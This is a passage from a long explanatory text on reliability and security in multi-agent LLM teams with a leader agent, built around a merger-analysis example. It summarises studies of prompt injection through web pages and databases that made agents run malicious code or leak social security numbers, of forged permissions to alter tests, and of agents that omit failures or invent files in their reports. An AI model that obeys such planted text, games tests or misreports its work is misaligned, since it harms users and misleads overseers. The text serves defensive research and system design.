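With $d = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to about 940 tasks. Kim and colleagues used between 20 and 100 per benchmark. Testing seven conditions (one agent, a flat team and the five ways of filling the role) would take almost 6,600 runs, and detecting a difference of 2.5 points instead of five would take four times as many.

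## What happens when the leader fails or is attacked

Experiments on whether a leader improves results normally use a leader that keeps running and that nobody tries to mislead. In everyday use, a leader can stop running, or make a mistake and carry on, or an outsider can turn it against the people it works for.

Suppose the leader of the merger team stops after sending its briefs. The workers finish, but nobody collects their reports and the investor gets no answer. This is called a crash fault. Now suppose the leader keeps running but misses the double deduction and reports \$560 million, which looks as plausible as the right answer. Or suppose an outsider plants text on a news site, the news agent reads it, and as a result the leader emails the investor's private files to a stranger. The last two are arbitrary faults, in which an agent keeps running but sends wrong or hostile messages.

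Software can usually detect when a leader goes silent, but most failures produce a wrong answer rather than silence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines 95 failed runs of agent teams. The team gave a wrong answer in 72 of them and no answer in the other 23, for example because it stalled or used up its budget. These were failures of whole teams rather than leaders alone, but a builder who prepares only for a leader that stops would probably miss most failures.

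### How much a standby or a vote helps

Suppose each agent leads soundly on 95% of jobs, and agents fail independently of one another. The builder could keep a second agent as a standby, which redoes the leader's work when the team notices a failure. If the team notices every failure, the job fails only when both agents do:

$$1 - 0.05^2 = 0.9975.$$

This is a reasonable estimate for crashes. Wrong outputs are harder to notice, and if the team catches only 60% of them, the success rate is

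$$0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.6 \times 0.95 = 0.9785.$$

The builder could also have five agents do the leader's work separately and take the majority answer. The probability that at least three of the five are sound is about 0.9988, by the same calculation as for five voters in an election.

Copies of one model don't fail independently, though. Suppose that on 3% of jobs, a weakness in the model makes every copy fail. A single leader still works correctly on 95% of jobs, but adding copies can't raise the success rate above 97%.

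| Arrangement | Independent failures | 3% of jobs defeat every copy |
|---|---|---|
| One leader | 0.9500 | 0.9500 |
| Standby, 60% of failures noticed | 0.9785 | 0.9618 |
| Standby, all failures noticed | 0.9975 | 0.9696 |
| Majority of five | 0.9988 | 0.9699 |

With the shared weakness, the majority of five is only 0.0003 better than one standby with perfect detection, and it needs five agents to do the leader's work on every job. Most builders would do better to improve detection or use different models.

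False alarms reduce accuracy only slightly by comparison. If the team also wrongly suspects the leader on 10% of the jobs it led soundly, the standby usually reaches the right answer anyway, and the success rate falls only from 0.9785 to about 0.974. However, the team has to repeat the leader's work after each false alarm.

Agents can also fail together because they read the same wrong information. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) inserted errors into six multi-agent workflows that answered questions requiring several facts. In every combination tested, accuracy was lower when the error was in the task text that all the agents shared than when it reached only one agent. If the regulator's database listed the wrong sales figure for the competitor, five leaders working from that figure would agree on a wrong answer.

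### Mistakes that spread from the leader

A leader's mistake can ruin the result even when every worker does its job well. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that 20% of the failed runs of CaptainAgent, a system in which a manager assigns tasks to a group of agents, went wrong at the start because the manager gave the group the wrong task. Across the whole set of runs, errors typically passed through five recorded steps before anything visibly went wrong, so a bad answer can be hard to trace back to the leader's instructions.

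*OrchestraBench* (2026) gives some idea of how well a current model copes with poor coordination. The experimenters gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a chain of arithmetic steps and inserted five kinds of fault. When a tool failed, the model always recovered by doing the calculation itself. When an instruction was ambiguous, as in a leader's vague brief, it reached the right final answer in only 9 of 30 runs. It never recovered from the other three faults, which were misleading material in the context, conflicting results from different workers, and acting too early. In those cases, the error reached every later step.

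The rates depend on the task's wording. When the experimenters gave the same chain a business setting, success after an ambiguous instruction rose to 40%, while recovery from a failed tool fell from 100% to 70%. The test shows that coordination errors can be hard to repair, but because it used one agent and simple sums, it doesn't show how often a real leader makes them.

A team that notices an error may still not fix it. The leader in Microsoft's Magentic-One system records progress in a ledger, which helps it notice when the team is stuck in a loop. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found that in 41% of its failed runs, the system had detected a problem but had not responded effectively. In the earlier calculation, a team that noticed 60% of its leader's errors but acted on only half of those would succeed on 96.4% of jobs, instead of 97.9%.

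### Which agent had the fault

An early experiment seemed to show that teams with a leader cope best with a faulty agent. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, put one faulty agent into each of six systems running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. The tasks were programming, mathematics, translation and judging texts. Average performance fell by 5.5 points in hierarchical teams, 10.5 in flat teams and 23.7 in linear teams, whose agents pass work in one direction. The drop for hierarchical teams is uncertain, because the paper's conclusion gives it as 12.1% and 9.2% under the two ways of introducing errors.

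In these tests, the leader was never the faulty agent. One hierarchical system had two debaters and a judge, and one of the debaters was faulty. The other had a faulty solver and a sound critic, and the critic gave the final answer. Huang and colleagues explain the small drop by the higher-level agent's access to several versions of the answer, which let it recover from one bad version. Their result is evidence that a sound leader can catch a worker's errors, but we can't infer from it what happens when the leader is faulty.

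In a smaller test, they also moved the fault to the agent that hands out the work. In one system, programming accuracy was 25.3% with a faulty instructor and 29.3% with a faulty assistant. In the other, it was 22.0% with a faulty product manager and 26.8% with a faulty programmer. Each difference amounts to seven or eight of 164 problems, which could easily be due to chance. The first system was flat and the second linear, so they still had not tested a hierarchical team with a faulty leader.

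A later experiment comes closer. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) arranged seven agents in a star, like the wheel in Leavitt's experiments. They made six agents faulty and put the one working agent either at the centre or at the edge. The table shows how often the agents' final answers were right.

| Sound agent | Safety judgements | Mathematics |
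|---|---|---|
| At the centre | 94% | 87% |
| At the edge, with a faulty centre | 34% | 74% |

The position of the sound agent mattered a lot for safety judgements but little in mathematics, though each task had only ten questions. Zheng and colleagues also used weaker models as the faulty agents and chose questions that weaker models tend to get wrong. The experiment is therefore closer to comparing a strong central agent with a weak one than a loyal leader with a hostile one.

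### Faults in the messages

Flat teams did far better than hierarchical ones when messages between agents were faulty. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) delayed, dropped or damaged messages in an experiment with more than 29,000 runs. Flat teams still succeeded 53.0% of the time, compared with 3.2% for hierarchical teams and 3.3% for linear teams.

This result only seems to contradict Huang and colleagues, because the two experiments tested different weaknesses. The hierarchical teams in the earlier study could compare several versions of an answer, so one bad version did limited harm. In the later study, almost all of the flat teams' advantage appeared when the faults were in messages carrying results to the agent that checks or decides. Flat teams often had another route for the same evidence. The layouts differed by less than 0.7 points when the faults were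 in instructions or tool results.

A leader is most vulnerable when each worker has information that nobody else has, as in the merger team. If the news agent's report arrived without the passage on the forced sale, the leader would subtract only the lost orders and report \$620 million, and nothing would look wrong. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, 76.2% of the failures caused by messages with missing parts gave no immediate sign of trouble.

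Moving to a flat layout fixed between 19.3% and 27.0% of the failed cases, while switching to another model fixed only between 0.2% and 4.5%. A builder who wants to keep the leader could let it read the workers' original files as well as their reports, so that it has a second way to get the evidence. This helps only if the fault hasn't also damaged the files.

### Attacks through material that workers read

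An attacker without access to the leader can still influence it through the workers, which read web pages, files and database entries that outsiders may have written and then report to the leader. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, tested whether such material could make a team run an attacker's program on the user's computer. They used AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, three software packages for building teams of agents, with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 models.

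Malicious web pages succeeded between 45% and 64% of the time, depending on how the system chose the next agent. Removing the leader didn't help. When agents in an AutoGen team took turns in a fixed order, the reported average success rate was 58%, the same as under one kind of leader and slightly below the 64% under another. Averaging the rates for individual models gives higher figures, 77% for fixed turns and 67% and 70% for the two leaders, so the leaderless team may have been the most vulnerable.

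Testing the agents one at a time would have missed this danger. GPT-4o teams never ran malicious code when a user directly asked them to, but they ran an attacker's code in 58% to 90% of attempts when they came across a malicious web page during an ordinary job. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a general property of multi-agent systems, in which agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe team.

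Data leaks can happen in a similar way. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) built a team with a leader, a database agent and an agent that sends email. Outsiders could get text into the database's public table but had no access to the private one, which held employees' social security numbers. The results table shows the average number of ordinary user queries per successful leak when the attacker didn't know how the database was organised. The ranges cover three database sizes.

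| Model running all the agents | Queries per leak |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7 to 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14 to 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34 to 56 |
| o4-mini | No leaks |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leaks |

Even the best models weren't safe in every setting. When the attackers knew more about the database, they obtained data from o4-mini about once in 500 queries on the smallest database. Claude Sonnet 4 never emailed the private data, but in a variant without the email agent, it copied the data into the public table between once in 500 queries and once in 78.

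A rate of one in 500 is still dangerous for a system in constant use. If 100 employees each make one query a day that encounters the planted text, the chance of at least one leak within five days is

$$1 - \left(\frac{499}{500}\right)^{500} \approx 0.63.$$

The leader is also a frequent target because every path runs through it. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tried 14 kinds of attack on a team of six agents that analysed financial documents. By their count, eight of the 14 were aimed at the leader. Attacks through tool results succeeded 43% of the time, attacks through messages between agents 31%, attacks on the leader's coordination 28%, and attacks in the user's own input 19%. They ran each attack on three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3) and reported the highest rate, so these figures are on the high side for the models tested. Newer models may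 resist better.

### Workers that know little of the system

Naik and colleagues argue, before describing their attack, that central control makes attacks less harmful. In a centralised team, only the leader knows about all the agents, so a hijacked worker doesn't know whom else to mislead or what tools the others have. For example, the news agent in the merger team couldn't ask another agent for the investor's files if it didn't know that such an agent existed.

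*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) partly supports the argument. The researchers attacked AutoGen teams running on ten models, with 50 attempts for each model and type of attack. The table gives the average share of attacks that succeeded.

| Source of the attack | Central leader | Fixed turns | Each agent picks the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | 82% | 79% | 68% |
| Material from tools and outside sources | 27% | 56% | 52% |
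| One hostile agent | 44% | 47% | 47% |

The central leader halved the success of attacks that came through outside material. It gave no protection against attacks in the request itself, which goes straight to the leader. It also gave hardly any against a hostile agent. The benefit may also depend on the software. CrewAI teams averaged safety scores of 37.1 with a leader and 36.0 without one, where higher is safer.

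OMNI-LEAK shows how the protection can fail. The database agent couldn't send email and had no information that another agent could. It only had to mislead the leader, which had that information and ordered the email agent to send the message. Withholding information from workers limits what a hijacked worker can do directly, but it doesn't limit what the worker can persuade the leader to do.

### Standby leaders and saved plans

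A leader that stops needs to be replaced. Raft does this automatically through elections, and with rotation, the next leader is already set. For a small team, a simpler option is to have ordinary software watch the leader and start a standby if it stops. This adds almost no overhead while the leader works, but the software may mistake a slow leader for a failed one, as can happen in the bully algorithm, so it should cut off the old leader's access before starting the standby.

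A standby leader is of little use if the plan was lost with the old one. Suppose a job takes five rounds and the leader is equally likely to stop in any of them. Without a saved plan and results, the new leader has to repeat an average of two completed rounds, plus the interrupted one. If the team saves both after every round, the new leader repeats only the interrupted round. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that saved state and the ability to replay the leader's steps improve reliability more than adding another worker would, because a failed leader affects the whole team.

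Replaying steps can cause mistakes, such as sending the investor the same email twice. Builders can avoid this by giving each action a fixed number and having the software skip any action whose number it has already processed. A saved plan also preserves any mistakes the old leader made. After an error or an attack, the standby should go back to the workers' original reports, or to a version of the plan saved before the trouble began.

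Builders of agent teams often prepare only for faulty workers. The system in *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026), for example, resumes or restarts a worker that crashes, but its designers assume that the parts supervising the worker are reliable.

The other agents can also replace a hostile leader if they recognise that it is hostile. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* discusses leader-based systems in which the agents reject a faulty leader's proposal and begin a new round under another leader. Each replacement takes another round, and an attacker who can predict the next leader can prepare to attack it too.

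### Limited permissions and filters

A builder can limit the harm from an attack without detecting it. In Paul and Nandy's system, each agent can use only the tools its role requires. Software outside the language models enforces this rule, so a hijacked agent's request for a forbidden tool fails. Paul and Nandy observed no successful use of forbidden tools under this rule and no added delay.

Permissions don't prevent an agent from misusing the tools it has. Attacks through tool results fell only from 43% to 34%, and attacks through messages between agents stayed at 31%. Strict limits also make a team less flexible, because the builder has to decide in advance what each agent will need. The merger team's leader has little need to send email or open private files. If a simple program delivers the leader's answer only to the investor, a hijacked leader can still give a wrong figure, but it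 can't leak the files.

Paul and Nandy combined these permissions with filters on incoming and outgoing text, signed messages, and a monitor that looks for unusual patterns of communication. Together, the four defences reduced the average success rate of attacks from 31.2% to 4.2% and added 225 milliseconds, or 4.7%, to a job. Signatures alone reduced the success rate of attacks through messages from 31% to 2.8%. This is surprising, because a signature proves only which agent sent a message, so a misled worker's false report would still have a valid signature. The record of sources attached to each message may explain part of the effect.

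The filter wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless text. A job in their system involves 15 messages, so if these false alarms are independent, about 29% of jobs would have at least one. The tests also used a fixed set of attacks. Paul and Nandy cite a review in which attackers who adapted to the defences succeeded more than 85% of the time, so the remaining 4.2% is probably too low for a determined attacker.

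### Several approvals for irreversible steps

Deleting data, paying money and sending private information are hard to undo, so a builder can require other agents to approve them. Suppose the leader proposes a harmful step on 5% of jobs, and each of two checkers independently notices the harm 60% of the time. If both have to approve, harmful steps go ahead on

$$0.05 \times 0.4^2 = 0.008$$

of jobs, or 0.8%. If each checker also wrongly blocks 5% of harmless steps, about 10% of harmless steps will be held up. That is too many for every web search, but acceptable for the few steps that can't be reversed.

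The checkers need to see the evidence behind the step, because if they see only the leader's summary, they may all approve the same mistake. They also need the power to stop the step. In several of Triedman and colleagues' CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings in it, but then reported success to the leader, and the leader had the code run. An agent in one of Kavathekar and colleagues' tests described a request to delete all quiz records as potentially malicious and deleted them anyway. Software should treat an objection like this as a refusal and hold the step until a person has reviewed it.

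Ordinary software should also count the approvals. If the agents have to reach agreement by exchanging messages, the classical limit in distributed computing is that fewer than a third can be hostile, so a team needs at least four agents to tolerate one hostile agent. If a trusted program counts the votes, three agents are enough, because the two honest agents can outvote the hostile one.

### Different models to lead and to check

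Using a different model for the standby or the checker addresses weaknesses that all copies of one model share. If the leader and standby had no weakness in common, the success rate with perfect detection would return from 0.9696 to 0.9975. Success rates with real models will fall between these two figures, because companies train the models on similar text and the models may receive the same wrong information. The builder also has to test both models in both roles, since some models work badly together.

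A team's resistance to attack depends on which role gets the more resistant model. Naik and colleagues combined Claude Sonnet 4 with GPT-4.1 mini, their most vulnerable model. With Claude leading and GPT-4.1 mini as the workers, the attack still succeeded about once in every 6 to 16 queries, because the database agent had reworded the attacker's instruction and the leader could no longer detect the threat. With the roles reversed, attacks succeeded at most once in 84 queries, and never in four of the six settings. A builder with only one resistant model should probably use it wherever the team reads outside material, even if that leaves a more vulnerable model in charge.

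An extra checking agent can recover much of the accuracy a team loses to a faulty agent. Huang and colleagues added an "Inspector", which read and corrected every message, to a linear team of programming agents. A faulty coder had reduced the team's accuracy from 76.2% to 43.3%, and the Inspector raised it to 74.4%. Telling every agent to challenge the others' work instead raised it to 70.7% without an extra agent, and using both methods raised it to 75.0%. They tested these methods with a faulty worker, so the gain with a faulty leader is unknown. An agent that can rewrite every message is also a new single point of failure. It would be safer for the checker only to report errors and let the agents that wrote the messages correct them.

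## Whether agents trust their leaders and workers too much

A checker that reports errors helps only if the other agents give its reports the right weight. Agents that trust too much don't check enough, but an agent can also trust too little, for example when it argues with an expert who is right. Either mistake can happen when workers listen to a leader, when a leader reads its workers' reports, or when a person reads the leader's answer.

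### Teams that water down their experts' advice

Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* that teams of agents did not quickly defer to a member they knew to be an expert, as they should have if agents trusted authority too much. Each team had four agents of equal rank, which held four rounds of discussion before a majority vote decided the final answer.

Some of the tasks come from research on human teams. In the first, the team has crash-landed on the moon and has to rank 15 items by how much they would help it survive. One agent, the expert, received the reasoning behind NASA's ranking. The team's error is the difference between each item's position in the team's ranking and in NASA's, added up over all the items. The second task is similar but set at sea, and in the third the team ranks candidates for student president. The table shows how much larger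 the team's error was than the error of the expert working alone.

| Task | Expert's identity unknown to the team | Researchers named the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Survival on the moon | 79% | 82% |
| Survival at sea | 56% | 59% |
| Student president | 99% | 74% |

Naming the expert made no clear difference. The drop of 25 points on the last task could be due to chance, because each of the two figures has a standard error of 18 or 19 points. The researchers had tuned their instructions to make the other agents defer as much as possible. Human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is, according to earlier experiments that Pappu and colleagues cite. However, the agents here ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small and now old models.

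The transcripts suggest that the agents looked for a compromise. In one discussion, the expert refused to move a portable heater up the list because the spacesuits already controlled the temperature. Another agent acknowledged the argument but proposed eighth place as a middle position. On the moon task, teams whose non-experts compromised more did worse relative to their expert (a correlation of 0.55), while teams whose non-experts deferred more did better. The student task showed the same pattern, but the correlations weren't significant on the sea task. The correlations don't prove that compromising caused the errors, since a team that finds a problem confusing may both compromise more and do worse.

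### Finding the expert and using the expert

Pappu and colleagues also found that teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their best member when they did not know who it was, though the paper reports these figures as applying even to teams that knew. It also chose the "best member" separately for each question, as a model that had answered it correctly. The figures therefore compare a team with a perfect selector rather than with its strongest model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks.

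| Benchmark | Best single model | Team, expert unknown | Team, expert named | Perfect choice for every question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 78 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 52 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 73.5 | 63 | 75 | 79 |

The largest shortfall is on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, where it is

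$$\frac{47.5 - 28}{47.5} \approx 41.1\%.$$

When the researchers named the expert for each question, the figure fell to 24.2%. Teams that knew their expert also beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks.

Pappu and colleagues split the shortfall into two parts. The improvement from naming the expert measures how much the team lost by failing to identify it, and the remaining gap measures how much the team lost by failing to use its expertise. On Humanity's Last Exam, the team lost 8 points in the first way and 11.5 in the second. Across the five benchmarks, the shortfalls add up to 65.4 points, and naming the expert closed 36 of them, or 55%. Overall, failing to identify the expert therefore lowered scores on these benchmarks at least as much as failing to use its expertise. The paper concludes that the use of expertise is the main bottleneck, which fits the survival tasks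 much better than these benchmarks.

Naming the expert would help less in everyday use, because the researchers chose each question's expert after checking which models had answered it correctly. No selector can do that with a new question. A team with a realistic selector would probably score between the two team columns.

### Why compromise also stops a saboteur

An expert has less influence in a larger team if the members tend to average their views. Suppose an item belongs in second place, the expert puts it there, and everyone else puts it tenth. In a team of $n$ agents, the average is

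$$10 - \frac{10 - 2}{n},$$

which is sixth place for two agents, eighth for four and ninth for eight. Pappu and colleagues tested teams of these three sizes and found that larger teams fell further behind their expert on all three of the human tasks, even when they knew who the expert was.

The same arithmetic limits the damage from a hostile member. If seven agents put an item in second place and a saboteur puts it tenth, its average rank is third. In another test, the researchers gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team. The team's results on the two survival tasks hardly got worse. Pappu and colleagues suggest that the habit of compromising explains this too, though they didn't test the link directly.

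This resistance may not extend to a hostile leader, because the saboteur had the same rank as the other agents and nobody had described it as an expert. Telling the agents to defer to one member would make the team more accurate when that member was right, but would remove this protection when it was wrong.

### An expert's title, a manager's power and a false permission

In other experiments, agents gave way far too easily. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) had models answer questions from a short text and then withheld the text. Another agent, presenting itself as either a peer or an expert, argued for the wrong answer. On average across 13 models, with 180 questions each, models switched from a right answer to a wrong one 43% of the time under pressure from a peer and 56% under pressure from an expert, compared with 13% without any pressure.

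The expert's title made 10 of the 13 models more likely to give way, including some strong ones. GPT-5.5 never gave way to a peer but gave way to an expert on 20 of 180 questions. When the models could still see the text, all except GPT-3.5 Turbo kept the right answer every time, even against an expert who cited a source. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave way half the time.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether an expert label matters, but their agents were in different positions. In the teams, three non-experts outnumbered the expert and could support one another. In Wang and Mannby's test, one agent faced the expert alone and could no longer check the text. An agent may therefore ignore a correct expert when other non-experts support it, but obey a mistaken one when it is alone and can't check the evidence. Workers in a centralised team are closer to the lone agent's position, because they can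 communicate only with the leader.

A leader also has powers that an expert lacks, such as assigning and rejecting work. Developers often give agents titles like "supervisor" or "chief technology officer", and *Belief in Authority* (2026) argues that most research on such roles has overlooked how they bias the other agents. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, list authority bias among 13 risks that arise when agents share a company's work. They place this risk in review and sign-off, where reviewers are supposed to weigh the evidence and judge independently.

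A formal role might therefore change behaviour even where a label of expertise doesn't, but Wang and Mannby tested the effect of a title, not of power over another agent's work.

A false claim to speak for someone in charge can also sway agents. In *The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026), agents had to repair software without changing its tests, but one test made the job impossible. Some agents were told in a forged message that someone in charge had allowed them to change the tests.

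| Model | Runs with the forged permission | Runs in which the agent changed a test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14 | 1, which it then undid |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20 | 0 |

No model changed a test just because another agent had done so. With so few runs, the difference between the two kinds of message could be due to chance. Zhang also had teams of three work on the same problem with a shared message board, and the agents usually checked one another's claims against the code before acting on them. In most runs the agents didn't obey the forged message, which is some reassurance about current models, but that message claimed to come from a human, so the experiment can't show whether agents would obey another agent that leads them.

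### Errors that a leader inherits from its workers

A leader reads its workers' reports instead of the original documents, so it may accept mistakes it would otherwise have noticed. Wang and Mannby measured this with 180 invented facts. They stored each fact in a collection of files that also contained a forged record supporting a wrong answer. A careful reader could notice two signs of the forgery, including a date earlier than that of the record it claimed to correct.

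In Claude Code, the leader ran on Claude Opus 5 and the weaker worker on Claude Haiku 4.5. Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, used two versions of GPT-5.6. The table shows how many of the 180 facts each arrangement got wrong because of the forgery.

| Who read the files | Claude Code, one forged note | Codex, one forged note | Claude Code, five forged documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader itself | 1 | 0 | 1 |
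| The weaker model working alone | 22 | 58 | 136 |
| The weaker model as the leader's worker | 20 | 44 | 75 |
| A worker as strong as the leader | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Delegating did no harm when the worker was as strong as the leader. The errors came from having a weaker worker read the evidence for the leader, which is what builders do to save money. This supports the earlier suggestion that builders shouldn't use weaker workers to pay for a strong leader, at least where the workers read material that may be false.

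Wang and Mannby's results don't fully support their conclusion that a team is only as safe as its weakest agent. With the single forged note, Haiku alone got 22 facts wrong. The team got 20 wrong, but Haiku had got 15 of those right on its own. With five forged documents, the team made little more than half as many errors as Haiku alone, so the leader must have corrected some of Haiku's errors.

The leader's own good record also depends on the kind of forgery. When the forged correction lacked the two warning signs, Opus 5 read the files itself and still got 175 of the 180 facts wrong. Reading the evidence directly helps only if something in it gives a careful reader reason to doubt it.

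The runs with the five forged documents showed where the warning got lost. When Opus 5 read the files itself, it noticed the missing information about the forgery's origin in all 180 runs. The workers mentioned the problem in their reports in only 96 runs. The team then gave the wrong answer in 21 of those 96 runs (22%), compared with 54 of the other 84 (64%). The warnings were not randomly assigned, so other differences between the reports may explain part of this gap.

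The 21 errors look like over-trust, because the leader had received a warning. The other 54 are harder to judge, because the software had removed the leader's file tools and the leader could only ask its worker again. In a separate simulation, Wang and Mannby gave five strong models a misled worker's report without the source. The models repeated the error in 751 of 757 cases, but made no errors in 780 cases when they could see the source. A leader that has only a plausible report can hardly do better than believe it, so the builder is at fault in that situation.

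Builders can reduce these errors in several ways. In a smaller test, the team got 15 of 40 facts wrong. Adding a verifier that made the worker quote the original record reduced this to three, and a verifier told only that the files might be unreliable reduced it to one. A leader instructed to read the record itself made no errors. These three results are too close to say which method is best. The merger team's leader could open the competitor's filing to check the sales figure that most affects the estimate, and leave the rest to the workers.

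### How a worker's name sways the leader

A leader often knows which model each worker runs on, and this can affect whose report it believes. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, tested eight leader models in three software packages. Each team had four workers: one with a risky goal, such as following harmful instructions hidden in an add-on, and three that served the user. In some tasks, the leader saw labels showing whether each worker was from its own model family, and the researchers could reverse these labels.

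With true labels, the leader obtained the risky worker's response in 25.9% of tasks. Reversing the labels raised this to 74.6%. The share of tasks in which that response determined the team's actions rose less, from 18.1% to 25.3%. In the paper's examples, the researchers also changed the set of workers when they changed a label, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

Even when another worker contradicted the risky advice, leaders still acted on it 72.0% of the time, averaged over 16 combinations of model and software. But the risky worker kept its influence after a contradiction in only 760 of 27,826 runs, and in many of the others no worker contradicted anyone. Mao and colleagues also planted a risky worker in every team, so the rates don't show how often this happens in ordinary work.

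The risk spread much less often when the leader corrected its plan early. With all four workers consulted, it spread in 13.4% of tasks if the leader made the correction before the first action, and in 56.5% if it did so afterwards. Objections also worked better when they came from a different model family. The leader still preferred the risky response in 24.0% of tasks after an objection from a worker in its own family, compared with 3.3% after an objection from a worker in another. This is another reason to check a leader's work with a model from a different family.

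Hiding the labels was the most consistent remedy, and it would also have prevented most of the factions in Del Giudice and colleagues' elections. With Minimax-M3 as leader, hiding them improved 20 of 24 measurements of how well the team handled risk. But the score for actual harm improved in only one of the three software packages and got slightly worse in the other two. Proving to the leader that the labels were genuine made the harm score worse in all three. Mao and colleagues' explanation is that proof makes a label more credible. A true label shows which model a worker runs on, but not whether the worker has read something harmful.

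### A manager that usually agreed

A leader may also fail to restrain a worker because the two share weaknesses. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop that an AI agent ran in the company's offices. The shopkeeper had given too many discounts and free items, so Anthropic added a manager agent, partly to stop this.

The manager refused more than 100 requests from the shopkeeper to go easy on customers, but it approved about eight times as many. That is an approval rate of roughly

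$$\frac{8}{8+1} \approx 89\%.$$

Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But the manager tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, each of which cost the shop the full price of an item instead of part of it. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have become profitable despite its manager.

The approval rate alone doesn't prove that the manager was too lenient, because some customers may have deserved a refund. Anthropic had also given the shopkeeper newer models and better tools, so nobody can tell how much difference the manager made. The refunds are better evidence, because they show that the shop switched from one form of generosity to another, which the manager allowed.

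Anthropic attributes the poor results partly to both agents running on the same model. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, neither agent noticed a problem. Another employee had to point out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Requiring the shopkeeper to look up prices and delivery times before making an offer was much simpler than adding a manager, and it was one of the most effective changes. This check did not depend on a second agent that was just as eager to please.

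### Failures that never reach the report

A leader or a user can't respond to a failure that an agent leaves out of its report. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks that were impossible to complete as asked. The agents reported to a user who could see only the final report. The researchers counted an agent as deceptive if its report looked like a success but the record of its actions showed a failure, whether or not the agent intended to deceive.

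| Problem | Reports that didn't mention it |
|---|---|
| The agent couldn't open the file | 62.5% |
| The file didn't contain the answer | 76.4% |
| The agent had no way to download the file | 72.0% |
| The file didn't exist | 60.7% |

These are averages, and the models differed widely. When the agent couldn't open the file, GPT-4.1 left this out 27.5% of the time and Kimi K2 97.5% of the time. When the file didn't exist, GPT-5 always reported this, while the other ten models together did so about a third of the time. In 45% of the tasks with a nonexistent file, the agent made up a file and passed it off as the real one.

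The tasks were designed to be impossible, so the percentages measure what happens after a failure, not how often agents fail. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more honest. GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained specifically against deception, was more honest on some of the tasks.

The way a user or leader writes a brief affects how honest the report is. Many of the tasks Guo and colleagues studied required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list. Removing this requirement reduced the share of unreported failures from 87.5% to 47.5% for one version of DeepSeek-V3.1, and by 22.5 and 35 percentage points for two other models. Anthropic's lead agent gives each worker an output format, and the leader of the merger team did the same. A builder can keep the format and add a field for anything the worker couldn't do.

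Telling the agents to report problems and not to guess also helped, but only lowered the rate for those three models from 64–83% to 25–50%.

### What the leader's summary hides from people

An investor who reads one report from the leader instead of three from the workers saves time, but sees only what the leader chose to pass on. If the filings agent couldn't open the competitor's latest accounts and used the previous year's sales without saying so, the leader's estimate of \$570 million would look just as exact.

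The figures on unreported failures give a rough idea of how much a clean report is worth. Suppose a worker fails at part of its job with probability $f$ and leaves a failure out of its report with probability $c$. If the report mentions no problem, the probability that it hides one is

$$\frac{fc}{1 - f + fc}.$$

With $f = 0.1$ and $c = 0.625$, the average for files the agent couldn't open, there is a 6.5% chance that a worker reporting no problem is hiding a failure. If a leader has three such workers and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one is hiding a failure is 18%. Instructions that lowered $c$ to 0.25 would reduce this to 8%. The leader's answer would contain no warning in any of these cases, even if the leader passed on everything it knew.

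Warnings can also be lost before they reach the reader. In Wang and Mannby's runs with five forged documents, 53% of the workers' reports kept the sign of a forgery. If a leader's summary kept the same share of the warnings it received, about 28% would reach the reader.

A good result can also hide poor control by the leader. Two Kimi models left the least harm of the eight leaders that Mao and colleagues tested in one software package, but they were also the most likely to act on advice that another worker had contradicted, at 92% and 100% of the time.

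Builders can make the summary easier to check. The leader could cite the original source of every figure, list the failures and disagreements the workers reported, and say which figures it checked itself. The software could attach the workers' reports unchanged, so the leader can't accidentally omit anything from them.

Even so, people have to open the sources for this to help, and a quick look may not be enough. If 2 of the 20 figures in a report have no real source, a reader who checks five at random finds at least one of the two with probability

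$$1 - \frac{15 \times 14}{20 \times 19} \approx 0.45.$$

Checking ten raises this to 76%. The investor would do better to start with the figures that affect the estimate most, such as each firm's total sales. None of these experiments tested human readers, so they don't show how much people actually check.

### Counting right and wrong leaders separately

An experiment on trust has to count how often agents follow a leader who is right and how often they follow one who is wrong. Consider only the cases in which a worker and its leader disagree and one of them is right. Let $p$ be the share of these cases in which the leader is right, $a$ the rate at which the worker follows a leader who is right, and $b$ the rate at which it follows one who is wrong. The worker ends up with the right answer at a rate of

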